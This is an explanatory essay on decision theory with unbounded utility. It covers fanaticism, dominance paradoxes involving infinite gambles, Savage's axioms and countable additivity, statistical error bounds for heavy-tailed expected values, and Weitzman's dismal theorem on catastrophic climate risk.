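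The exponential utility function illustrates the result. It avoids the Egyptology objection only if the same formula applies to losses, which leaves utility with no lower limit. If c is 10¹¹, losing a trillion lives has a utility of about −22,000, while a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of losing five trillion lives has an expected utility of about −5 million. The agent would therefore sacrifice a trillion people to avoid that chance, although the expected loss is only 0.005 lives. Adding a lower limit prevents this but brings back the Egyptology objection, because past lives can again affect the agent's choices.

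Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the remaining views. The most general principles count against fanaticism, but restricted versions support it. It seems that neither argument for fanaticism is decisive, and that anyone who rejects fanaticism must still explain why the restricted principles fail.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

Beckstead and Thomas end by arguing that people may have to be fanatical in practice even if fanaticism is probably false. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is correct, and you handle this uncertainty too by maximising expected utility. Suppose also that you prefer one option to another whenever some theory you take seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights.

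If even one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum. For example, let

u = u₁ + 10⁻⁶ × u₂,

where u₁ always lies between 0 and 1 and u₂ is the number of lives saved. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ people then adds 10,000 to your expected utility through u₂, which is 10,000 times the greatest difference that u₁ could ever make. Lowering the weight on u₂ only means that the prize has to be larger.

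Beckstead and Thomas think this may instead show a mistake in how the argument treats uncertainty about values. One alternative, from Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, is to follow whichever theory you find most probable. Someone who does this and thinks value is probably bounded won't be a fanatic, but will have to ignore every other theory, even one they think is almost as likely to be true.

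## Which principles of choice cannot be kept together

Beckstead and Thomas found that every response to the devil's trades leads to some preference that looks wrong. People can accept such a preference but not a contradiction, and Paul Christiano proved in two ways that unlimited value contradicts simple principles about mixtures (gambles whose prizes are themselves gambles). Neither proof assumes that the agent has a utility function or can compare every pair of gambles.

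### A gamble that is better than itself

Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. If we don't assume a utility function, "more than twice as good" has to mean that you prefer an even chance of the better outcome, with nothing otherwise, to the worse outcome for certain. Saving 1, 3, 9, 27 lives and so on is such a series if, at every step, you prefer an even chance of saving three times as many people to saving the smaller number for certain.

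The other premise is dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a mixture with something better makes the whole mixture better. (Stochastic dominance is a different principle, which compares the chances of reaching each level of value.)

Now take the gamble in the first two columns of this table, and replace each prize with the one in the third column.

| Probability | Lives saved | Replacement |
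|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | an even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | an even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | an even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | an even chance of 0 or 27 |

The rows continue forever. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than the old one. But the chance of saving nobody in the new gamble is half of the total probability, or 1/2. The chance of saving one person is half of 1/2, the chance of saving three is half of 1/4, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the old gamble, so the gamble is better than itself.

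The proof adds only probabilities, never utilities. Probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so their order makes no difference, and the contradiction doesn't come from rearranging a divergent series. The proof also doesn't require preferences to be transitive or each outcome to be twice as good as the last. If you would accept all the devil's trades, a gamble whose probabilities fall by 0.1% from each prize to the next produces the same contradiction.

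A defender of unbounded utility might weaken dominance, and accept only that if every part of a mixture is at least as good as before, so is the whole. Christiano showed in a later proof that this isn't enough. Suppose G saves 0, 1, 3, 9 lives and so on with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, 8/81 and so on. Replacing the prize of one life with nothing can't improve G, and it raises the probability of saving nobody to 5/9. Each remaining prize can then be paired with an equal probability of saving nobody, and the pair replaced with the next prize down for certain. An even chance of saving three people or nobody becomes saving one for certain, an even chance of saving nine or nobody becomes saving three, and so on. None of these changes is an improvement, so G is at least as good as the result, H, which saves nobody with probability 1/9, one person with probability 8/27, three with probability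 16/81 and so on. But G is the same as a three-quarters chance of H and otherwise nothing, and almost everyone thinks that a three-quarters chance of something good is worse than having it for certain.

### A gamble that is both better and worse than nothing

Christiano's second proof of 'inconsistency' allows bad outcomes as well as good ones, and it assumes a much weaker dominance principle. Under this principle, a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every part is worse.

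Suppose a gamble saves 1 life with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can group the results in pairs, starting with the first two. If the result falls in the first pair, there is a 2/3 chance of saving 1 life and a 1/3 chance of losing 3, an average loss of 1/3 of a life. The next pair has an average loss of 3 lives, and the one after that a loss of 27. Someone who goes by these averages thinks that every pair is worse than nothing, so the whole gamble is too.

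We can instead leave the first result on its own and pair the rest. The first result saves one life. The first pair gives a 2/3 chance of losing 3 lives and a 1/3 chance of saving 9, an average gain of 1. The following pairs have average gains of 9, 81 and so on. Every part is then better than nothing, so the whole gamble is too.

The averages are only a convenient way to choose the numbers. The proof works for anyone who has these preferences between doing nothing and a series of two-outcome gambles. If you decline to rank the infinite gamble, as expected utility theory does with gambles of this kind, you have to accept that a mixture can fail to be better than doing nothing even though every part of it is better.

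Indifference causes the same problem. In the alternating gamble, where the possible results are winning 2, losing 4, winning 8, losing 16 and so on, each successive pair of results is as good as nothing. If a mixture of things as good as nothing is itself as good as nothing, the whole gamble is worth nothing. But if we set aside the first win and pair the remaining results, those pairs also cancel, so the same gamble is worth as much as an even chance of winning 2 units.

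Someone could hold that value is unlimited in only one direction, for example that things can get worse without limit but not better. This avoids the second proof, but the first one still works with the preferences reversed. Another way out is to believe that any decision has only finitely many possible outcomes. Christiano doubted that this leaves much of the idea of unbounded utility. If you might face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, then your parents faced an infinite mixture when they decided how to raise you. He suggested that people committed to unbounded utility might do best to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. He later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance instead, though he still found it jarring.

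### Tickets that lose their appeal once you know the prize

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) reach a similar conclusion from the St Petersburg gamble. They imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and would always choose an option that is certain to turn out better. No single outcome can be as good to her as a ticket for the gamble, because an outcome worth no more than some finite amount is worse than the ticket, and one worth more than every finite amount is better than anything the ticket could pay, and so better than the ticket. Using infinite numbers for utilities doesn't avoid the problem, and Ord's hyperreal value for the gamble is open to the same objection.

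Having no exact price for something isn't necessarily irrational, but Lin can also lose money. Suppose she owns a ticket, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for another St Petersburg ticket, decided by a different coin, plus $100. The trip costs $50, so she goes. On the doorstep, she learns that the other ticket is worth $16, so the swap would give her $116. Her own ticket is still undecided and is worth more than that to her, so she refuses and goes home with her original ticket and $50 less. The same thing would have happened whatever the other ticket had been worth.

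Lin could avoid this loss by predicting that she will change her mind. But Russell and Isaacs describe a second case, much like Kosonen's money pump for fanatics, in which she loses money because she predicts her choice. This time the stranger will tell her what her ticket is worth and then offer her a fresh one in exchange for it and $100. She knows she would accept, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting.

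Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question whose possible answers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where you give each answer some probability. If you would prefer B to A whatever the answer, you should prefer B to A now. Lin prefers ticket B once she knows what ticket A pays, and ticket A once she knows what ticket B pays, so by the principle she should now prefer each ticket to the other. Restricted to questions with finitely many answers, the principle is essentially Savage's second axiom. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for Savage's version, such as that it keeps you from paying to avoid information, apply equally to theirs.

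In Christiano's variation on the story, suppose you hold a St Petersburg ticket. Once you know your prize, you would exchange it for a 50% chance of a new ticket, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. If you would make the exchange whatever the prize, you might as well make it before you learn the prize. A 50% chance of a ticket is then at least as good as a ticket, and by the same reasoning so is a 1% chance.

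One reply is that rational people keep their plans. MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, compares Lin's situation with two puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box alone, but once the boxes are in front of you, you would gain by taking both. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he can tell that you will pay him in town, where you will no longer have a reason to. People who can commit in advance do better in both, so a need for commitment may not count decisively against unbounded utility. But MichaelStJules finds commitments messy and risky, and thinks bounding utility is a cleaner solution. Russell and Isaacs are more critical of the reply, because it leaves Lin with a theory that guides her first decision and none of the later ones.

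Other philosophers think that a person's choices at different times are like the choices of different people, who can each be rational and still do badly together. This may be right, but it would also excuse violations of Savage's axiom. Lin's case also differs from McGee's bets because she has only a few options. An agent offered McGee's bets can say that whenever it stops, it could have done better by accepting one more. Lin has no such excuse, because she could have kept her ticket and her money all along, and nothing on offer was sure to be better.

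You could also exempt from the principle any gamble that is better than all of its own prizes, since every theory behaves strangely in some infinite case, and principles developed for finite gambles may need adjusting. Christiano replied that such gambles aren't exotic exceptions for someone who values each additional life equally. He had become unhappy with unbounded utility when he tried to work out the value of accelerating technological progress and found no sensible way to get a coherent answer.

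### How much the Sure Thing Principle rules out

The Countable Sure Thing Principle doesn't quite require a bounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than one to the park, and the park better than staying home. She compares gambles by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, because any chance of the aquarium, however small, beats the park. But she never faces an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, so she avoids Lin's problems.

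Russell and Isaacs prove that, for an agent that can rank all gambles consistently, the principle allows exactly those preferences that work like Maggie's. Each outcome gets a list of bounded numbers, and the list can be infinitely long. The agent compares two gambles by the expected value of the first number, then by that of the second if the first are equal, and so on. An agent can care infinitely more about each day than about the next, forever, but it can't care infinitely more about each day than about the one before. Russell and Isaacs admit that nobody would have chosen this structure because it looked natural.

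Russell and Isaacs also doubt their own premise. McGee pointed out that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so distant that you should prefer a chocolate bar today to a thousand years of perfect happiness starting then. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a Methuselah who says he would rather have any chance above zero than a dollar, if it offered enough extra years of life. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, but he would have Lin's problems. They distrust the common feeling that tiny chances of huge prizes are worthless, since people in a classic experiment would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. They conclude that they aren't sure what to think, which seems fair given the evidence.

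### When the same chances lead to different rankings

Most theories of choice assume that two gambles are equally good if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Russell and Isaacs report a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showing that unbounded utilities conflict with this assumption, given a few other modest assumptions.

Ticket Z is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket. The payouts of tickets X and Y depend on Z's prize and a separate toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, X pays 2 and Y pays double Z's prize. If it lands tails, X pays double Z's prize and Y pays 2. X and Y each have the same probability of paying any given amount as Z, as with the gambles in Russell's two galaxies.

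Suppose that a further coin toss decides whether you receive X's prize or Y's. If Z pays 8, you have an even chance of 2 or 16, which is worth 9. In general, if Z pays z, you have an even chance of 2 or 2z, which is worth z + 1. This is better than Z however the earlier tosses land, so by dominance an even chance of X or Y is better than Z. But if X and Y were each exactly as good as Z, an even chance of X or Y would be exactly as good too. So if you can compare all three, you have to prefer at least one of X and Y to Z, even though all three give the same chances of the same prizes. Meacham used the theorem to argue instead that some gambles can't be compared.

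A related conflict arises for people who care about everyone equally. It involves stochastic dominance and two other principles:

- Impartiality: only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, not who or where they are.
- Anteriority: two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both, and the same prospects if they do exist.

Goodsell proved in 2021 that nobody can satisfy all three, provided that adding two people to some population makes it better or worse. For example, imagine pools of 4, 8, 16 possible people and so on, all of whom would have equally good lives. Coin tosses choose the first pool with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8 and so on. Under one option, half of the chosen pool comes to exist, and a second coin decides which half. Under the other, the second coin decides whether the whole pool exists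 or nobody does.

Every possible person has the same chance of existing under both options, so by anteriority the options are equally good. But the half-pool option has a half chance of creating 2 people, a quarter chance of creating 4, an eighth chance of creating 8, and so on. The all-or-nothing option creates nobody with probability 1/2, and has the same chances as the half-pool option of creating 4 people, 8 people and so on. By impartiality and stochastic dominance, the half-pool option is therefore better. If the pools stopped at some size, the all-or-nothing option would make up for its chance of creating nobody with a small chance of creating more people than the half-pool option ever could. It has no such advantage in an endless series, because there is no largest pool.

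Russell's example of lives in two galaxies shows a similar conflict between stochastic dominance and separability, the principle that you can ignore whatever your options don't affect. That conflict also depends on assuming impartiality, or at least that a large enough gain far away can make up for any loss nearby. These results are awkward for anyone who wants to add up welfare without limit, because separability and principles like anteriority are among the main arguments for adding up welfare. An agent with a bounded function of total welfare can keep stochastic dominance and impartiality, but it still has to violate both anteriority and separability.

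### Dominated acts in Savage's theory

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, found that an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms may be willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. The axioms also imply that utility is bounded, and defenders of a bound often present them as a standard of coherence.

This happens because Savage required only finite additivity. Under this rule, if no two events on a finite list can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends the rule to infinite lists. Without it, every event on an infinite list can have probability zero even though one of them is certain to happen.

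*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) uses a "uniform" probability over the positive whole numbers. Even numbers have a probability of 1/2 and multiples of 7 have a probability of 1/7, but each single number has a probability of zero. Suppose one act pays 1/n if the number is n, and another pays 1/(n + 1). The first pays more whatever the number is. But it pays more than 1/1,000 only if the number is below 1,000, which has a probability of zero, so its expected utility is at most 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for every smaller positive amount, so both acts have an expected utility of zero and the agent is indifferent between them.

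This loss is small compared with Lin's loss of $50. As Stinchcombe observes, for any positive amount, the agent is certain that the difference between the acts will be smaller. Wakker also shows that Savage's agent never strictly prefers the worse of two such acts, and that the tie can't occur between acts with finitely many possible outcomes.

A more serious problem is a set of bets that Ernest Adams devised in 1962. Suppose one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on will be drawn, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to only 1/2, and the other half is spread uniformly over all the numbers, so it adds nothing to any single one. For each number, someone offers to pay the agent an amount equal to its probability, and the agent must pay 0.9 if that number is drawn. The first bet pays the agent 0.25 for an expected cost of 0.225, and the others are favourable too. But an agent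 that accepts them all receives 0.5 in total and is certain to pay 0.9. Although bounding utility helped with McGee's bets, it doesn't help here because no payment is larger than 0.9. As before, an agent that considers the whole set as one choice can refuse it. With countable additivity, the probabilities would add up to 1, so the agent would receive 1 and pay 0.9.

Finite additivity can also reproduce Lin's reversals. Suppose two people each draw a number from the uniform distribution, and you treat the draws as independent. If you learn only one of the numbers, whichever one it is, you are certain that the other is larger, because only finitely many numbers are not larger than the one you learned. Stinchcombe describes a money pump by Seidenfeld and Schervish that exploits the same weakness. The agent pays to take a bet and will then pay to get out of it, whatever it learns.

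These examples use particular probabilities that a reasonable person might reject. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 post by Li with joint proofs by Li and Jingni Yang, extends the result to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms. If there are as many states as whole numbers, the agent must be indifferent between some two acts even though one is never worse than the other and is better throughout an event of positive probability. If there are more states, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility, an optional axiom of set theory that limits sets to those that can be built by explicit definitions.

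The proof divides an event of positive probability into infinitely many pieces, each with probability zero, and improves the outcome on every piece, by a smaller amount on each successive one. For any n, the first n pieces together have probability zero, and a large enough n makes the improvement on the remaining pieces as small as you like, so expected utility doesn't rise. The example shows that Savage's axioms don't guarantee a preference for what is certain to be better. Li says that it isn't a money pump and doesn't show that expected utility theory is wrong.

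### Whether countable additivity solves the problem

Countable additivity removes the dominated ties. If countably many pieces each have probability zero, so does the event they make up, and an improvement on that event no longer matters. According to *On rereading Savage*, Villegas showed in 1964 that adding a continuity axiom on events makes Savage's probabilities countably additive. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) give a version of Savage's theorem that allows both finitely and countably additive probabilities, and they state the extra condition that countable additivity requires.

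The agent can then no longer rank every act. Savage let acts depend on any set of states, which *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) calls a universal domain. The paper lists several ways to prevent the ties, including countable additivity, a restriction on acts and a separate axiom requiring dominance. With countable additivity, some sets of states have no probability, so the agent can't evaluate acts that depend on them. Stinchcombe keeps Savage's original acts by adding states to the theory. The two acts in his example are equal on the added states, which have all the probability. But some sets of the added states then have no probability.

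Savage knew this and said that he had found no argument for requiring countable additivity. He also thought that many people find it natural to use a uniform probability over the whole numbers. In *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, Liu (2020) argues that Savage's reason for leaving out the requirement is inconclusive.

Adding countable additivity doesn't remove the bound on utility. The proof of the bound still works because its two St Petersburg gambles depend only on coin tosses, which still have probabilities. Defenders of a bound can therefore avoid dominated ties without giving up much. But they can no longer criticise restricted theories just for leaving some acts out, because their own theory now does so too. They can still say that the two restrictions are very different, because the acts they exclude depend on sets so irregular that nobody can give an explicit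 example, while restricted theories exclude the St Petersburg gamble, which anyone can describe in a sentence.

A commenter on MichaelStJules's post objected that even this demands too much, since the agent must have consistent preferences about physically impossible acts. MichaelStJules replied that people usually call something physically impossible when they mean it is extremely improbable. We could be wrong about physics, and even a tiny probability is enough to reintroduce the St Petersburg gamble.

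### What each response gives up

An agent that restricts its probabilities can satisfy all of these principles for the gambles it considers. For example, Wakker's extension of Savage's theory to unbounded utility covers any distribution with a finite average, including the normal distribution. The restriction becomes a problem only if someone takes an excluded gamble seriously.

Finer rules rank some of those gambles, but they can't satisfy dominance for infinite mixtures. Tarsney's rule is a partial exception. Without background uncertainty, it never ranks an even chance of saving three people above saving one for certain, so Christiano's proofs don't apply to it. But it leaves many ordinary choices open. Ignoring tiny probabilities seems to give up the most, because it violates dominance even for finite mixtures, as when a ten-sided die pushed a 1 in 5,000 chance below the threshold.

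| Response | What its defenders give up | An example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the utility function | Unlimited value and, for impartial agents, separability and anteriority | A chocolate bar today is worth more than a thousand happy years that start late enough |
| Restrict the probabilities | The assumption that any infinite mixture of acceptable gambles is acceptable | The agent must give the full St Petersburg gamble a probability of zero |
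| Compare infinite expectations by finer rules | Dominance for infinite mixtures | Lin pays $50 to avoid learning what her ticket is worth |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | Dominance even for finite mixtures | The agent pays to give up a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a million people, then pays to get it back |

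## Whether data can put error bounds on an expected utility

So far, the agent has had a probability for every outcome, but people often have observations instead. They try a policy in a thousand towns, or run a simulation a thousand times, and use the average result to estimate the expected utility. The earlier error bounds depended on how much probability the agent had examined, hypothesis by hypothesis. With observations, the usual error bound is a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a fixed procedure. A procedure for 95% confidence intervals must give a range that contains the true average at least 95% of the time. Whether a useful procedure exists depends on what the agent knows about extreme outcomes before seeing any data.

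### Outcomes in a known range

Suppose every possible utility lies in a known range of width R. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then gives the confidence interval

sample average ± R × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of independent observations and δ is the chance of error that the agent accepts. With 1,000 observations, 95% confidence and a range of 1, the margin is about 0.043. The interval is valid for every distribution in the range.

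The margin is proportional to the range, so a range of 10⁹ gives a margin of about 43 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many observations, and reducing it to 0.043 would take 10²¹ observations.

Hoeffding's interval is often wider than necessary, as Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*. They describe alternatives that are narrower when the observations vary little. Even if all 1,000 observations are identical, one of these has a margin of about 1% of the range, which is 10 million if the range is 10⁹.

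No method can do much better. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 10⁹ and all 1,000 observations are 0. An outcome with utility 10⁹ and a probability of just under 0.3% would have a 5% chance of never appearing in the sample, and it would add about 3 million to the expected utility. A valid 95% interval must therefore extend to about 3 million.

A bounded utility function has a known range, but that range can be enormous compared with the value of ordinary goods. With the exponential function and c set at 10¹¹ lives, utility lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 observations give a margin of error of 0.043. That margin equals the utility of saving more than four billion people. Reducing it to the value of one life would take about 2 × 10²² observations.

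### Outcomes without a known range

Now suppose the agent knows only that the average is finite. In 1956, Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no useful confidence interval exists in this case. As Jain and colleagues state it, the theorem applies to any family of distributions with finite averages, provided that every number is the average of some member and every mixture of two members is also a member. If a procedure's intervals contain the true average at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the family, they also contain any other number at least 95% of the time.

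This is because a rare outcome can change the average without affecting the sample. Suppose the true average is 5. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a value of 10⁹ raises the average by 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 observations won't include the new outcome and will look just as they would have without it. A valid procedure has to give an interval containing 1,005 at least 95% of the time when the new outcome is possible, so it must also do so at least 94.9% of the time when the outcome is impossible and the average is 5. Making the new outcome rarer and larger brings this figure as close to 95% as you like, and the same argument works for any number in place of 1,005.

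The intervals must therefore contain any two numbers at least 90% of the time, however far apart the numbers are, so at least 90% of the intervals are infinitely long. Collecting data until the average seems to have settled doesn't help, because the theorem also applies when the stopping point depends on the data.

If utility has no upper or lower limit, the family of all gambles with finite expected utility meets the conditions of Bahadur and Savage's theorem. So an agent that considers only these gambles still cannot use a sample alone to bound the error in its estimate of an expected utility. It could if it also knew how fast the probabilities of extreme utilities fall, but it would have to learn that from another source.

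Data can still bound expected utility on one side if utility itself is bounded on that side. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) studies values that are never negative. Missing a rare, enormous outcome can then only make the estimate too low, so data can give a lower bound on the average but not an upper one.

One way to find a lower bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the average is above 1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes half of their current money on each observation, so an observation of x multiplies the money by (1 + x)/2. If the average is 1 or less, these bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the first eight observations are all 2, the gambler has 25.6 units, and we can conclude with 95% confidence that the average is above 1. Zhu and Duchi proved a 2003 conjecture that, for a sample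 of fixed size, the gambler can choose the fraction to stake after seeing all the data.

If an option's possible harm is limited but its possible benefit isn't, data can show that the option is better than an alternative of known value, but not that it is worse. The reverse is true if the possible benefit is limited but the possible harm isn't.

### A known limit on the spread

If an agent knows an upper limit on the standard deviation σ (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), it doesn't need to know the range. Outcomes with a combined probability p can then contribute at most σ√p to the difference between the mean and any estimate that ignores them. If σ is at most 1,000, an unseen one-in-a-million outcome can contribute at most about 1. The outcome worth 10⁹ in the example above would raise σ to about a million, so the limit excludes it.

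Chebyshev's inequality implies that the ordinary average of n observations with standard deviation σ is within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. This is adequate for 95% confidence, but the margin grows quickly as δ shrinks, because one extreme observation can pull the average far from the true mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys better methods. The simplest is the median of means, which divides the observations into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

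An extreme observation distorts only its own group's average. If each group has m observations, then by Chebyshev's inequality each average has at least a 3/4 chance of being within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of the k averages can be further away only if at least half of them are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k to make this probability at most δ gives a margin of about σ × √(32 ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the total number of observations.

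Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, describe an estimator that reduces the influence of extreme observations without dividing the sample into groups. The chance that its estimate is too high by more than Δ is at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2), and the same bound applies to the chance that it is too low by more than Δ. They proved that for no other estimator does the chance of such errors fall at a faster exponential rate as n grows. The table gives the guaranteed margins for 1,000 observations.

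| Method | 95% confidence | All but one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.14σ | 32σ |
| Median of means | 0.31σ | 0.67σ |
| Van Parys and Zwart's estimator | 0.09σ | 0.17σ |

You can calculate the median of means without knowing σ, but you need σ to calculate its margin of error. The sample's standard deviation is not a reliable substitute. In the earlier example, the true σ is about a million, but 99.9% of samples contain no evidence of this. The confidence intervals in *Can we have it all?* (2025) are valid for every sample size and agree with the textbook intervals in large samples, but they also require limits on moments, which are averages of powers of the values. The paper notes that Bahadur and Savage's theorem would apply without such limits.

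If σ is infinite, the agent may still know a limit on the average of |x − μ|ᵖ, where μ is the mean and p is between 1 and 2. The median of means then has a margin proportional to (1/n)^((p−1)/p), and Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator has a better rate. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a version whose estimate itself doesn't require knowing p. Halving the margin takes 4 times as many observations when p is 2, 8 times as many when p is 1.5, and 2,048 times as many when p is 1.1. Van Parys and Zwart found that under still weaker conditions, the best margin shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of n, or more slowly.

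An agent that ignores tiny probabilities doesn't need a limit on σ to get an error bound. Suppose it uses tail discounting with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the gamble has no losses. The largest of 30,000 observations then has a 95% chance of being above every utility that the agent counts. With this approximate range, the agent can use further observations to put an error bound on the discounted value. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, finding the range takes 6 × 10¹⁵ observations.

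### The average of St Petersburg plays

The St Petersburg gamble shows how misleading a sample average can be when the expected utility is infinite. If prizes come up in proportion to their probabilities, 1,023 plays yield 512 prizes of 2, 256 of 4, and so on up to a single prize of 1,024. Each of the ten prize levels adds 1,024 to the total, so the average is about 10.

With twice as many plays, you can expect to see one more prize level, which raises the average by about 1. The average therefore reaches only about 20 after a million plays, and reaching 100 takes about 10³⁰ plays. Someone who applied the textbook formula to the 1,023 plays would report an expected utility of 10, plus or minus 2.7.

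Real samples are much less regular. In 1,000 plays there is an 11% chance of winning at least one prize of 16,384 or more, which adds more than 16 to the average. The average then drifts down until another huge prize is won. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states the general result that if a quantity has an infinite mean, its sample average almost surely grows without limit.

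But no sample can prove that the mean is infinite. If the bank ended each game after 40 tosses, the expected utility would be 40, but the chance that a million plays would reveal the limit is only about one in a million. An agent that estimated its expected utility by drawing programs at random from the universal prior would have the same problem. Each particular 50-bit program comes up about once in 10¹⁵ draws, so the average could seem settled for a very long time before a program with an enormous utility appeared.

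### Losses with infinite means

Insurers and banks face a practical version of this problem. Chen and Wang collect estimates of how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. If the probability of a loss above N falls roughly as N⁻ᵃ, the expected loss is infinite when a is below 1, as with the utilities discussed earlier.

| Type of loss | Estimates of a |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
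| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber risks | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |

Researchers estimate a from the largest few per cent of the observations, so the estimates can be rough. If only 50 losses are large enough to use, an estimate of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data can't rule out a finite mean.

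The world has only a finite amount of money, so no actual loss of money can be infinite. Chen and Wang defend these models because they fit the data better than models with finite means, but warn that results can vary with the limit someone imposes on losses. For example, if the smallest loss is 1 and a is 0.85, the expected loss is 47 with a limit of a million, 144 with a limit of a billion, and 415 with a limit of a trillion.

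The standard advice to diversify is also wrong for these losses. Suppose the chance of a loss above N is 1/N. An insurer that covers one such risk has a 10% chance of losing more than 10. If it covers half of each of two independent risks instead, the chance is 11.5%. Chen and Wang report that spreading losses of this kind makes every high level of loss more likely, so by stochastic dominance the insurer shouldn't diversify. They also suggest comparing infinite-mean losses percentile by percentile, which is much like Meacham's sorted comparison.

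### The dismal theorem

An expected loss can be finite for someone who knows the distribution but infinite for someone who has to estimate it. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considers how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries, after subtracting the damage from warming.

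Call this amount C, and let today's consumption be 1. Economists often use the utility function −1/C, so the loss of utility, 1/C, doubles whenever consumption halves. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and known standard deviation s. The expected loss is then e^(s²/2), or about 1.65 if s is 1.

Now suppose people don't know s and have to learn it from n past observations. They start with a prior over s that doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and update it by Bayes' rule. Values of s much larger than the estimate become improbable but never impossible. Averaging over all possible values of s turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails.

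Far from the centre, the probability density at ln C = −y is proportional to y^(−(n + k)), where k depends on the prior, and the loss is eʸ. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected loss is infinite however large n is. More observations only increase the value of y at which the product of density and loss starts to grow.

Weitzman called the general version of this result the "dismal theorem". It doesn't require a normal distribution, and it covers a wide range of risk-averse utility functions. Strictly, it concerns expected marginal utility, or how much people today should give up to guarantee a little more consumption in the future. The problem is similar to the one in Bahadur and Savage's theorem, because a finite sample contains little information about very rare outcomes. Weitzman's agent relies on a prior for those outcomes, and the prior makes the expectation infinite.

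A prior that gives large values of s much less probability would keep the expectation finite. But as Weitzman points out, its value would then depend heavily on the choice of prior, which the data can't settle.

Weitzman gave rough probabilities of 5% for eventual warming of more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C, to show that the problem might matter in practice. He based them on 22 studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and adjusted for gases that warming might release from soils and the sea floor. He called the figures "unbelievably crude", but thought this kind of uncertainty was a reason to take the extremes more seriously.

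### Nordhaus's criticism

William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects first to the utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of destroying everything. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

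He also argues that fat tails alone don't make expected marginal utility infinite. In his simplified model, the probability of a severe fall in consumption declines as a power of the consumption that remains. Expected marginal utility is then infinite only if people are risk-averse enough to outweigh that decline. Using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated the power at about 4 for large falls and 2.4 for the very largest. With a power of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 on the usual scale, but the utility function −1/C implies a risk aversion of 2.

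This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but seems weak evidence about the end of civilisation. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. A worldwide collapse could follow a different pattern that the sample would not show.

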